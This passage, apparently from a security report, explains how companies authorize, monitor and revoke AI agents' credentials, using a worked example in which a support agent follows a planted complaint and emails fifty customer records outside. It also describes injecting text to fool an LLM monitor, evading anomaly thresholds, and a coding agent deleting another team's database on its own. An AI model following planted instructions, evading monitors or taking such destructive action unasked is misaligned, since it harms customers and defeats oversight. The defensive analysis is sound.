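Suppose the accounting company uses a bug tracker run by another company. The accounting company's issuer can't create a token for the tracker unless the tracker's owner agrees to trust the issuer.

A draft IETF standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), provides a common way to do this. The engineer logs in through her company's identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. The host program then asks the identity provider for a short-lived signed statement. In it, the identity provider states that this user may reach this MCP server through this client, as the Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains. The program presents the statement to the tracker's issuer, which checks the signature and returns its own access token.

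Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an official MCP extension based on ID-JAG. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, describes the extension as stable, although ID-JAG is still a draft. Atlassian, which sells a widely used bug tracker, has added support for the extension in a private beta. Atlassian still decides what its own tokens permit after validating the other company's statement.

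With this arrangement, an administrator can decide centrally which outside servers employees' agents may reach. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients. That should be true of new tokens, but a tracker that checks tokens offline could accept an existing one until it expires.

The signed statement covers a user, a client and a server, but not a task or a chain of sub-agents. South finds a similar gap in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to hand work to one another. A2A describes how agents should authenticate, but not how to restrict what agents further down the chain may do.

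### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

With token exchange, the support agent has to contact an issuer whenever it hands over less access than it has. Attenuation lets a holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer, and nobody who receives the narrower token can widen it.

Birgisson and colleagues introduced the best-known design, macaroons, in 2014. It relies on a keyed hash, a fingerprint of some text that only someone with the right key can compute. Suppose the records service has a secret key K and gives the support agent a token with the identifier "records":

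1. The service computes s₀ = H(K, "records") and gives the agent the identifier and s₀.
2. The support agent adds the restriction "customer 4411 only". It computes s₁ = H(s₀, "customer 4411 only"), using s₀ as the key.
3. It gives the coding agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
4. The coding agent could add "until 11:00" in the same way, using s₁ as the key.
5. When the service receives the token, it starts from K, recomputes the whole chain and checks that every restriction holds.

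To remove "customer 4411 only", the coding agent would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁.

Any service that can verify a macaroon has the secret key K, and could therefore also create one. Later designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, so services can verify tokens without being able to create them.

The method does not help choose the right restrictions. CAPMAS, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, combines macaroons with software that matches permissions to the meaning of the task. The cryptography stops later agents from widening the permissions, but it cannot correct permissions that were badly matched at the start. Holders also do not have to narrow a token before passing it on, so a misled support agent could give away the original.

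Attenuation also restricts each copy of a token separately, so it doesn't cap their combined use. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each limited to one item. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which each one reserves a purchase before making it. The system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step, or both agents could reserve the same purchase.

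Retries cause the same problem. A purchase that times out may still have gone through. An ordinary program can repeat the request with the same identifier, so that the shop recognises the duplicate. A language model might instead try a different shop or split the order, and the identifier would no longer match.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Suppose the coding agent takes work from both the support agent and a release agent, which prepares new versions of the accounting software. The coding agent also sends tests to a testing agent run by another company. The accounting company discovers that the support agent has been forwarding planted instructions and withdraws the support agent's right to give the coding agent work.

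If the company revokes the coding agent and everything below it, it also wrongly stops the release agent's work. If it revokes only what appears in its own records, it can miss agents that should stop. For example, if the support agent were the only source of authority, the coding agent would stop but the outside testing agent would carry on.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They represent delegations as a graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first has delegated authority to the second. The graph starts from roots, the principals that everyone has agreed to trust. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If G is the graph and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose authority are

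reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

that is, those that a path reached before the withdrawal and none reaches afterwards. In the example, the coding agent and the testing agent both remain active, because the path through the release agent survives. The company has to apply the rule to each permission separately. Otherwise the coding agent might keep access to customer records that only the support agent had given it.

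When several delegations are withdrawn at once, their effects must be calculated together. If the company withdraws the support agent's and the release agent's delegations together, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other path as intact and revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, and checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

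The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a delegation. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the correct result in 35.7 percent of cases, and revoking only within one company did so in 49 percent. VERA was correct every time, but its own rule defined what counted as correct, so this result shows only that the software follows the rule. The researchers designed the workflows, so the other methods' error rates are a poor guide to real systems.

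Their examination of 28 applications by other developers is better evidence that shared agents are common. Of the 47 graphs they extracted from the code, 31 contained an agent with several possible sources of authority. However, 29 of the graphs contained loops, which VERA cannot handle until someone separates the repeated rounds of work.

Another company can check a VERA revocation without seeing the whole graph or contacting a central service. The company that delegates signs each delegation, and the company that runs the receiving agent signs a list of the delegations it has accepted. If someone leaves out the release agent's delegation to make the coding agent look as if it has lost access, the evidence does not match the signed list. The check works only if the companies sign honest lists.

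VERA also relies on other software to deliver revocations. Liu and colleagues estimate the remaining exposure by multiplying the agent's rate of operations by the sum of the token lifetime and the delivery delay. If a revocation took a minute to arrive, an agent making ten calls a minute with five-minute tokens could make 60 more calls.

Keeping a shared agent running makes sense when the problem is with one of the agents that delegate to it. If an attacker controls the coding agent, the company should revoke all its authority, whatever delegation paths remain. But Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request that a service has already accepted, or recall data that someone has already received.

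### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

A credential broker holds the repository key, so the key does not have to be stored in a file that the coding agent can read. To upload a change, the agent sends a request to the broker, which checks the agent's identity and permissions, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the result. South describes a similar gateway that exchanges a modern agent token for the plain key that an older service expects, which would suit the repository.

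Because the broker holds the repository key, a planted instruction can't make the coding agent print it in a public bug report. But if the instruction is to upload malicious code, the broker may attach the key to the upload request and send it, so the attacker can still use the key through the agent.

Under SUDP, a proposal by Zhou and Zhang, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and the component that holds the credentials carries out only an operation that matches it. An approval to upload a change to the invoice export would not let the agent delete the repository. However, users who are asked for approval often may start approving requests without checking them.

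The company has to trust the broker completely, since an attacker who gains access to it could use every credential it holds. The broker also has to identify its callers reliably. If it serves any program on the coding agent's machine, malware there can use the credentials through the broker without stealing them. Finally, the broker must hold the only copy of the key. If the nightly build script keeps its own copy where the coding agent can read it, the broker adds very little protection.

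### Checking every call and its arguments

Software between the agent and its tools can also check each call before it goes out. South recommends splitting this check between an enforcement point, which intercepts the call, and a decision point, which applies the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". One team can then maintain the rules for all the company's agents.

These rules can cover the details of a call as well as the type of operation. The support agent's token permits sending mail, but a rule could allow mail only to the address in the customer's record. Progent, a research system, applies conditions like this to tool calls and requires approval before anyone extends the agent's permissions. ToolFence, another research system, also checks where sensitive values came from. It could accept an address from the customer database but refuse the same address if the agent had copied it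 from an email.

Such a rule stops the support agent from emailing fifty records to a stranger, even if the planted instruction has misled the model. This works only if the attacker's text cannot influence the rules. Conseca, which derives rules from a task's context, therefore uses only context that someone has designated as trusted.

The company has to trust that the rules describe the right objects and effects. If a rule lets the coding agent delete any database whose name begins with "test", the check will approve the deletion even if the name points to a database that another team needs. ZTAC, a system for coding agents, addresses this by identifying the object a name refers to before the decision, then confirming that the operation reaches the same object. Tools can also change. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool might begin forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name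 or arguments, so the old rule would still approve it.

Some tools are too general for this kind of check. The coding agent's tool for running commands takes a single argument, the text of the command, and that command might start a script that does almost anything. The company therefore also needs to restrict what the running program can reach. AgentBound does this for MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts the web requests of agents that use a browser.

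### When every step is permitted

The support agent is allowed to read customer 4411's record and to describe the bug to the coding agent. Suppose it includes the customer's bank details in the description. The coding agent is allowed to post to the company's public bug tracker and copies the description there. Anyone can then read the bank details, even though each service received a valid token with the right audience and scope, and each call could pass a check on its own arguments.

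Surapani and colleagues call limits on such combined effects "aggregation bounds" and rank them among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Harm can also build up through repetition, for example when an agent allowed to read one record at a time reads all of them.

Some systems address this by checking calls against the agent's history. Bounded Agents, for example, keeps a session record and a budget, and rejects prohibited combinations. A company could set a limit of twenty records an hour, or forbid public posts after an agent has read a customer record. But the ban on posting would also block harmless bug reports, and rules like these cover only combinations that someone thought of. The checker must also see every relevant call, which is difficult when the records service and the bug tracker belong to different companies.

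Information-flow control tracks the data instead. The system attaches a label to customer 4411's record, such as "support staff only", and anything derived from the record inherits the label. When the coding agent tries to post the bug description, the system checks the label against who can read the public tracker and blocks the post. Labels can also record how trustworthy data is. If text from the mailbox is labelled "untrusted", the system can refuse to send confidential mail to an address found in that text.

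Language models make this difficult because any part of the input can affect any part of the output. After the support agent has read one customer's record and one email, a cautious system would have to treat everything the agent writes as confidential and untrusted. CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, avoids this by using one component to plan from the user's request and another to process untrusted data. An interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks the sources of each value and checks the rules at each tool call.

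The system also needs exceptions, or the coding agent would never receive the bug description. One exception might let the description leave the support department after software has removed the customer's details, but the protection then depends on how well that software works. Restricting the form of the data is not enough. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when the agent asks whether a confidential draft is approved for release. An attacker who controls the answer can still decide whether the draft leaves the company.

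Labels also have to stay attached to data each time it moves between systems. If the support agent saves the description in a ticket system that has no place for a label, the next agent will read it as unlabelled text. Proposed partial remedies include multi-CaMeL, in which agents exchange trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, and GAAP, which keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. A company can adopt such methods for its own agents, but it can't make an outside service preserve the labels.

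Information-flow rules also do little about harm that involves no disclosure and no attacker. If the coding agent has permission to delete databases and decides by itself to delete one that another team needs, no confidential data leaks and no untrusted text has influenced the decision. The company would have to restrict deletion itself, require approval for it, or notice the deletion in time to restore the database.

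## How monitoring of agent behaviour works

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful actions in time to limit the damage. Software records what agents do, detectors search the records for signs of misuse, and a person or program responds to any they find.

### What the logs contain

Suppose the support agent follows the planted complaint, looks up fifty customers and emails their records to an outside address. The company can look for traces in four places:

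| Source of the log | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Which program requested a token, when, for which service and with what scope | What the program did with the token |
| Records and mail services | Each request, the token behind it and the network address it came from | Why the agent made the request |
| Support agent's host program | The text the model received, its tool calls with their arguments and results, and its messages to other agents | Use of a stolen token on another computer |
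| Company network | Destinations and volumes of data | Usually the content, because it is encrypted |

In this case the issuer's log looks normal because the agent requested its usual tokens. The mail log contains the outside address, but only the host program's log connects the email to the planted complaint. If a thief had used a copied token instead, the host program would have recorded nothing, and the company would depend on the services' logs.

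OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of field names from an open-source logging project, gives host programs a common way to record these events. It has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and each tool call's name, arguments and result. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still has "development" status, makes it optional to record the messages that a model receives. A company that leaves this option off may be able to see that the agent sent an email but not the text that led it to do so.

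Privacy and cost are good reasons to leave message logging off. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and a full log of the support agent's work would duplicate much of the customer database. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more detailed logs make detection easier but cost more to store and process and expose more private information.

An attacker who has broken into the agent's server can also falsify the host program's log. Some logging systems include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone with a separate copy of a later hash can detect the change. This protects entries written before the break-in, but the attacker can still add false ones afterwards, so the services' own logs are a useful check.

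### Joining the logs of different services

To follow the fifty records from the database to the outside mailbox, an investigator needs a value that appears in both services' logs. Microsoft puts several such identifiers in the access tokens issued by Entra, its identity system, and copies them into the logs of its mail, file-sharing and chat services:

| Identifier | What an investigator can find with it |
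|---|---|
| Object ID | Actions by one user or program |
| Session ID | Actions with any token that came from one login |
| Unique token identifier | Actions with one particular access token |
| Device ID | Actions from one registered device |

Microsoft says that before these identifiers were available, investigators had to piece attacks together from several tables, often with limited accuracy. Some summarised mail entries and entries from background processes still lack the identifiers. The session ID comes from an interactive login, so if an agent logs in with its own secret, an investigator may have to trace its activity one token at a time.

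These identifiers link the services to one another but not to the agent's conversation. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for generative AI doesn't include one for the credential behind a tool call, so the company has to add it. The field should record the token's identifier rather than the token itself, because anyone reading the log could use the token.

The trail may also end where the company's own systems end. Otsuka and colleagues find no standard that makes different organisations' logs consistent or even compatible in format. If the coding agent sends a test to another company's agent, the accounting company may have to ask the other company what happened next.

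A shared credential such as the repository key makes uploads hard to trace inside the company too, since a thief's upload would look the same in the log as the coding agent's or the build script's. Sharing also makes misuse harder to detect. The build script uses the key at night and the coding agent uses it by day, so activity at any hour looks normal. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6 percent of organisations ran agents on shared keys. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the guidance that CISA and its partners released in May recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and logging its behaviour continuously.

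Monitoring software also has to recognise the new identities. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that agents appear in the sign-in logs under type labels that existing rules and alerts don't recognise. Updating those rules and alerts should be fairly easy, since Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) notes that these logs have the same format as those of ordinary service accounts.

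Kim and colleagues describe a more basic disagreement over whether to attribute an action to the human operator, the agent or the individual task. A log can record all three if the token includes them. Even then, the log will identify the engineer and the support agent, but not the stranger who wrote the planted complaint.

### Fixed rules and decoys

A fixed rule describes an event that should always raise an alert, such as more than twenty record lookups in an hour. It needs no history, so it works from the first day, and an engineer can see exactly what triggered it.

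Elastic's rule *Microsoft Entra ID Session Reuse with Suspicious Graph Access* detects token theft by flagging a login followed shortly by a request from a different network address in the same session. It runs every five minutes on the past hour of logs. It would miss malware that uses the token on the support agent's own server, and it could raise a false alarm if a cloud provider moved an agent to another server mid-session.

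Elastic, which sells security software, recommends detection rules that focus on outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination. It advises companies to keep these rules active even for approved agents, because when an attacker runs code through a legitimate program, the logs record the activity under that program's identity. Kim and colleagues caution that fixed rules miss new kinds of attack.

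Decoys are fake credentials, records or services that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The company could leave a fake cloud key that gives no access to anything in a file on the coding agent's machine, and raise an alert whenever anyone tries to log in with it. If the company puts a different fake key on each machine, the alert also reveals on which machine the thief found the key.

Because no task requires the fake key, an attempt to use it is strong evidence of misuse. Reading it is much weaker evidence, since a coding agent might open the file containing it while searching for the cause of a bug. Similarly, an agent that looks up a fake customer record may be going through the entire database, although the company must exclude backups and other jobs that read every record.

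Decoys only catch an attacker or agent that comes across them. If the planted complaint names fifty real customers, the support agent never touches the fake record.

### A baseline for one agent

The company can compare an agent's new behaviour with a baseline, which is a record or model of that agent's normal behaviour, instead of writing a rule for each kind of misuse. This requires enough history to build the baseline, and features that change when something goes wrong.

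Suppose the company has data on the last 999 complaints that the support agent handled. For each feature of a new complaint, the monitor counts how many earlier complaints, k, were at least as extreme. It then calculates

score = −log₁₀((k + 1) / 1,000).

A value that every earlier complaint matched or exceeded scores 0, and one more extreme than any of them scores 3. The monitor adds up the scores and raises an alert if the total is above 4. The planted complaint produces these results:

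| Feature | Planted complaint | Earlier complaints at least as extreme | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records read | 50 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Email to an address outside the customer's record | Yes | 19 | 1.7 |
| Size of the email | 400 kilobytes | 9 | 2.0 |
| Services the agent had never used before | 0 | 999 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 6.7 |

An ordinary complaint, with one lookup and a typical-length reply to the customer, scores about 0.3. The total is useful for ranking but is not a true probability, because the features are correlated. For example, an email containing fifty records is bound to be large.

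The same settings can raise a false alarm. A business with twelve branches, each with its own customer record, might ask the support agent to send all their statements to its accountant. If four earlier complaints involved at least twelve lookups and 39 involved an email at least as large as this one, this harmless request scores 5.4. Raising the threshold to 6 would prevent this alert but would also miss somewhat smaller thefts.

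A patient attacker can stay below the threshold. Fifty complaints that each ask for one customer's record would score only about 2 apiece. To catch him, the monitor needs a feature that covers a longer period, such as how many customers' records the agent has sent to the same address in a month.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline for each agent. According to Microsoft, it flags agents that access unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often, or try to reach resources they aren't authorised to use. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose account is already under suspicion. Entra ID Protection would probably miss the planted complaint, because the support agent signs in to its usual services at its usual rate. The arguments of its tool calls are unusual, but sign-in data does not include them.

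### Sequences of calls and networks of agents

Some detectors model the order of an agent's calls. The support agent usually reads a message, looks up the customer and then replies or hands the bug to the coding agent. A simple model counts how often each call follows another. Suppose one lookup follows another only 2 percent of the time. A run of fifty lookups, each normal on its own, repeats that step 49 times, so the model gives the run a probability of at most 0.02⁴⁹.

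*TraceAegis* (2025) distinguishes sequences that break the expected order from those that don't make sense in context. If the support agent replied before looking up the customer, it would break the order. If it looked up customer 4411 and then sent that customer's invoice to someone else, the order would be normal but the recipient would be wrong. A detector therefore needs the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name.

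*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reduces each step an agent takes to one of four letters. X stands for reading or searching something new, V for checking earlier work, P for planning and E for everything else, such as writing files. This makes it easy to compare agents that use different tools, but it doesn't distinguish an email to a customer from an email to a thief, because both are E. Tool calls alone don't reliably reveal planning, so the model has to label those steps itself, and a misled model might label them wrongly.

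Graph methods monitor several agents at once. They represent each agent, tool and service as a point, and each call or message as an arrow between two points. If a customer's bank details reach a public bug tracker through a series of permitted steps, each step may look normal by itself. A graph detector can still flag the whole path because it leads from confidential records to a public page. To reconstruct the path, the detector needs logs from every service and identifiers that link those logs.

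A monitoring system also has to distinguish an attack from a sensible division of labour. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties in monitoring several agents. If all the support agents start sending payment questions to one agent, that agent may have become the specialist, or an attacker may be using it to collect payment details.

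### Language models as monitors

A language model can read the log of a task and judge whether the agent's actions fit the request. It doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of misuse. For example, it could flag an agent that read fifty records while handling an invoice complaint, when nothing in the complaint justified it. But this method needs detailed logs, and reading them all takes time and money.

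OpenAI uses a monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts staff. If an agent works for three hours and does something harmful in the first ten minutes, a review at the end may come too late. OpenAI says that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

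Companies can also use language models to sort the alerts that other detectors produce. Elastic's software groups related alerts from different machines into one description of a possible attack, so an analyst doesn't have to open thousands of alerts one by one. This does not help with attacks that trigger no alerts.

Prompt injection can also affect the monitor, because the log it reads includes the attacker's text. An attacker who plants a complaint might add that the security team has already approved the export. The company can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a list of the agent's actions without the untrusted text, but the monitor then has less context for judging them. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, the same text may cause both to fail. It is therefore safer to keep fixed rules for the most dangerous actions, such as deleting databases, regardless of the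 monitor's output.

### Why normal behaviour changes

An agent's behaviour can change for many legitimate reasons. If the accounting company launched a payroll product, the support agent would begin handling questions that don't appear in its baseline. An engineer might add one sentence to the agent's instructions, asking it to check a customer's past complaints, and its typical number of lookups could suddenly triple.

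The model can also change without the company doing anything. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says that a program may request a model by its general name and receive a particular dated version. It recommends recording both, so that engineers can trace a change in behaviour to a new version.

The company can keep a separate baseline for each combination of model, instructions and tools, but the monitor then has little history after each update. The company could build some by running the new version on saved complaints before releasing it. Alternatively, the monitor could keep updating a single baseline, but an attacker who increases the number of lookups slowly enough might then cause it to treat large exports as normal. Kim and colleagues warn that adaptive detectors remain open to evasion, and that agents' behaviour varies so much by chance and context that harmful actions are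 hard to separate from harmless ones.

Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. This objection is weaker for agents with a narrow job. The support agent may word every reply differently, but it has only a few tools, runs on one server and does one kind of work. A human support worker might log in from a hotel, change shifts or help another department. The agent is more regular in these respects, so a request from an unfamiliar address is more suspicious. It also handles many complaints a day, so a baseline builds up quickly.

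The coding agent is much harder to monitor this way because it can run any command, and each bug may require a different sequence of commands. The company would do better to rely on decoys and rules about outcomes for that agent.

### Responding to an alert

A detector is never certain, so the response should depend on the strength of the evidence and the possible damage. The main options, from mildest to most severe, are:

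| Response | What it does | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Starts an investigation while the agent continues | An analyst's time |
| Ask for approval | Holds one action until a person decides | A delay, and less attention to later requests |
| Narrow the scope | Leaves the agent with only safer permissions | Some tasks fail |
| Revoke the token | Ends access for everyone using that token | Work stops until the agent gets a new one |
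| Stop the agent | Ends all its current work | Unfinished tasks and leftover servers |

The right response also depends on the kind of misuse. If a thief has copied the support agent's token, stopping the agent doesn't affect the thief, so the company has to revoke the token. If a planted email has misled the agent, revoking only the access token achieves little, because the host program will use its refresh token to get another. The company should stop the agent and remove the email before restarting the agent. An attacker with a foothold on the machine can fetch new credentials, so the company has to cut off the machine as well.

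In the worked example, the score reaches only 3.0 after all fifty lookups, then rises above 4 when the agent tries to send the email. A monitor that checks calls before they go out can hold that email and ask a person to approve it, whereas one that reads the mail log afterwards can only report that the records have gone. Kim and colleagues recommend that approval requests explain the intended action, its risks and its consequences. "Send 50 customers' records to an address not on file?" would be much easier to judge than "Allow the agent to send mail?"

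Delays also matter when someone steals a token. Suppose a thief copies the support agent's records token at 10:00, just after the issuer creates it, and reads twenty records a minute. A rule raises an alert at 10:05, but the analyst who receives it has no authority to revoke tokens and doesn't find someone who does until 10:40. The records service checks tokens offline, so the stolen one works until it expires at 11:00. The thief gets 1,200 records, the same number he would have got from that token without the alert. If the detector could revoke the token itself, and the service looked up each token before accepting it, he would have got about 100.

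Otsuka and colleagues therefore want services to include anomaly detection when they check a credential, so that a hijacked agent loses access even if its token is still valid. Microsoft Entra already offers a version of this. When an administrator confirms that an agent is compromised, Entra sets the agent's risk to high, and a policy can then block it if the customer has already created one. Microsoft describes all its agent risk detections as offline, so the block is likely to come after the activity that prompted it.

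False alarms do more harm when software responds to them automatically. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary tasks, so even a fairly accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms, and each could leave customers without support. An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately to shut the agent down. It therefore makes sense to automate responses that the company can easily reverse, such as holding one email, and to require stronger evidence, such as the use of a decoy key, before software stops an agent completely.

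The analyst's verdict also affects later alerts. In Entra, "confirm safe" tells the system to stop flagging similar activity, while "dismiss" closes the case but lets similar activity raise new alerts. If an analyst wrongly confirms the fifty-record email as safe, the system may not flag the next one.

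## What mathematical models say about rotation and detection

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or until someone detects the theft and revokes it. Simple arithmetic shows how much expiry and detection each shorten the thief's access. More elaborate models cover how often to replace a key, how many false alarms to expect, and how far an attacker can get with one stolen credential.

### How long a stolen token works

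Suppose every token has a lifetime L, and a thief copies one at a random moment. The time left on it is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. If the thief needs a time t to do what he wants, he succeeds when more than t is left:

P(success) = 1 − t/L if t is less than L, and 0 otherwise.

Five minutes is a realistic value for t, since at least one documented intrusion took about that long. The last column of the table gives (L − t)²/2L, the average time the thief has left after those five minutes, counting failed thefts as zero.

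| Token lifetime | Chance that the thief succeeds | Average time left for further use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99.7% | 11 hours 55 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 91.7% | 25 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 0% | None |

Cutting a token's lifetime from a day to an hour barely affects a thief who needs only five minutes, but it removes most of the time available for a longer attack. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of harm. Deleting a server takes one request, while reading a large customer database one record at a time can take hours. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives another example of harm that grows with time, in which a thief repeats a hotel booking with a long-lived token.

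The zero in the last row holds only if the service allows no margin for wrong clocks and the thief is fairly slow. A two-minute margin raises the thief's chance of success with a five-minute token to 29 percent. A script that needs only five seconds would succeed with 98 percent of five-minute tokens.

Thefts from agents often don't happen at random points in a token's lifetime. Malware on the support agent's server can copy each token as it arrives, with its full lifetime remaining. But if tokens last an hour, a log file that someone posts a day later contains only expired ones.

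A thief may also get several chances. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes how a secret can spread from a model's input into conversation histories, logs, memory stores and generated code. If each chance independently succeeds with probability P, the thief succeeds at least once in n chances with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With ten-minute tokens, having five chances instead of one raises the thief's probability of success from 50 to 97 percent.

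### Adding detection and revocation

Let D be the time from the theft to its detection, and R the further time until services refuse the token. The thief's access ends at expiry or after D + R, whichever comes first. If D + R is shorter than L, his average access is

(D + R) − (D + R)²/2L.

Suppose the company takes 20 minutes to detect a theft and another 10 to revoke the token:

| Token lifetime | Average access without detection | Average access with detection |
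|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 29.7 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Detecting a theft helps greatly when tokens last a day, but not when they last ten minutes, because they expire before anyone can respond. Expiry also ends a thief's use of a token when nobody notices the theft.

The calculation changes if the thief has a foothold, a stolen login secret or a usable refresh token, because he can then replace each access token when it expires. His access lasts for D + R, regardless of token lifetime. If a foothold goes unnoticed for three days, he can keep his access throughout by collecting 864 five-minute tokens in a row.

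In this case, R has to include the time to remove the source of the new tokens, whether that is a refresh token, a login secret or the foothold itself. The token lifetime matters only for the last token, and only if services check it offline.

Under planned rotation, long-lived keys can also stay valid for longer than the schedule suggests, because the old and new keys overlap. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, recommends such an overlap. With monthly rotation and a one-week overlap, each key works for about 37 days.

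### Limiting operations instead of time

Agents act quickly, so the number of operations may matter more than the number of minutes. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, estimates the damage after revocation much as Liu and colleagues do, by multiplying the agent's speed by the remaining token lifetime. His simulations measure time in steps called ticks. An agent that makes 100 calls per tick, with 60 ticks left on its token, can make 6,000 unauthorised calls.

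Parakhin's alternative is a token that allows a fixed number of calls, n, before the agent has to request another. Once the company revokes the agent's access, the issuer refuses that request, so the agent can make at most n more calls, however fast it works. With n = 50, the simulated agent made 50 unauthorised calls instead of 6,000.

The agent in that simulation worked at a constant speed, so the result confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence about real systems. The advantage also disappeared at lower speeds. In a simulation of ten slower agents, the average number of unauthorised calls was 32 under the operation limit, 30 under ordinary expiry and 15 when the issuer sent out revocations immediately.

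The limit of n calls applies only after revocation. Until then, an attacker with a foothold can keep requesting new tokens, so the attacker's total is the agent's call rate times the detection time D, plus up to n. At 100 calls per tick, with D at 10 ticks and n at 50, the total is up to 1,050 calls. Parakhin also points out that an attacker could choose the most harmful operations within the limit.

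### FlipIt, a game of secret takeovers

The formulas so far leave out the attacker's decision about when to steal. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) includes it in a game where an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as the company's repository key. The attacker chooses when to steal the current key, and the defender chooses when to replace it.

Either player can move at any time, but each move has a cost. Neither can see who controls the key without moving. A player's score is the share of time they control the key, minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

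Suppose a defender replaces a key every d days and an attacker steals it every a days, each starting at a random time, with d no longer than a. The attacker then steals the key in a fraction d/a of the defender's intervals and controls it for half of each such interval on average, so he controls it for d/(2a) of the time. If the defender replaces the key every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 20, the attacker has a working key a quarter of the time.

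If each theft costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth to him, his score is

d/2a − k/a = (d/2 − k)/a.

This is negative whenever d is less than 2k, however often he attacks. For example, if a theft costs him the equivalent of five days of control, replacing the key more often than every ten days makes stealing it unprofitable. His best strategy is then not to attack.

An attacker who learns when the defender last moved is much harder to drive out. He can steal each new key as soon as the company creates it and keep control until the next replacement. To make this unprofitable, the company has to replace the key more often than once every k days (five in the example). If it uses a slower fixed schedule, the attacker controls the key almost all the time. Such an attacker is realistic, because a thief can find out that a key has changed by trying the old one.

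The defender can respond by choosing her intervals at random. If they follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last replacement happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. His best response is then to attack at fixed intervals or drop out. In van Dijk and colleagues' simulations, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time plus a random delay, which raised her score by 15 to 140 percent, depending on the costs.

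Random schedules work less well against an attacker who can't observe replacements, because a theft is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. A stolen key works for another five days on average if keys are replaced every ten days, but for another ten if the intervals are exponentially distributed with an average of ten days. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that a fixed interval with a random start beats every random schedule of the same average frequency when neither the defender nor the attacker learns about the other's moves.

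Attackers don't always gain an advantage from seeing when keys are replaced. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) models an attacker who notices when a key expires but whose attack times vary at random. A fixed schedule is still a best response for the defender in this model. The case for random rotation is therefore strongest when the attacker can steal the new key right away.

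For a company, making rotation easy matters more than choosing the exact schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend that the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's, so that the defender can move often enough to drive the attacker out. Issuing a new access token takes almost no effort, but replacing the repository key by hand takes an administrator's time and risks breaking the nightly build. Automating that work would help more than fine-tuning the interval.

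### Where FlipIt does not fit agents

In the basic game, the defender's move always ends the attacker's control, and the next theft takes the attacker fresh effort. This assumption fails when the attacker has malware on the server, because malware that copied the last token can copy the next one with almost no effort. k is then close to zero, and no practical rotation schedule makes the attacker drop out. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a variant in which patching a machine does not remove an attacker who used an unknown flaw, but reinstalling its software does. Similarly, replacing an agent's token leaves the malware in place, while cleaning the server removes it.

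In the game, an attacker also gains more the longer he keeps control. This fits a spy who wants to read the support mailbox for a year, but not a thief who copies the customer database in an hour and never returns. Prompt injection fits even less well, because the attacker never holds a credential.

Another rule, stated in *BG-FlipIn* (2025), is that nobody can control only part of the resource. However, when an agent uses several systems, an attacker might hold the mailbox token but not the one for the cloud account. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources and, according to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), covers both attackers who need every resource and attackers who need only one.

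If an attacker controls each of three credentials 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, he holds all three at once 0.1 percent of the time and at least one 27 percent of the time. If three services store a customer's bank details, each copy behind one of these credentials, he needs only one credential to read them.

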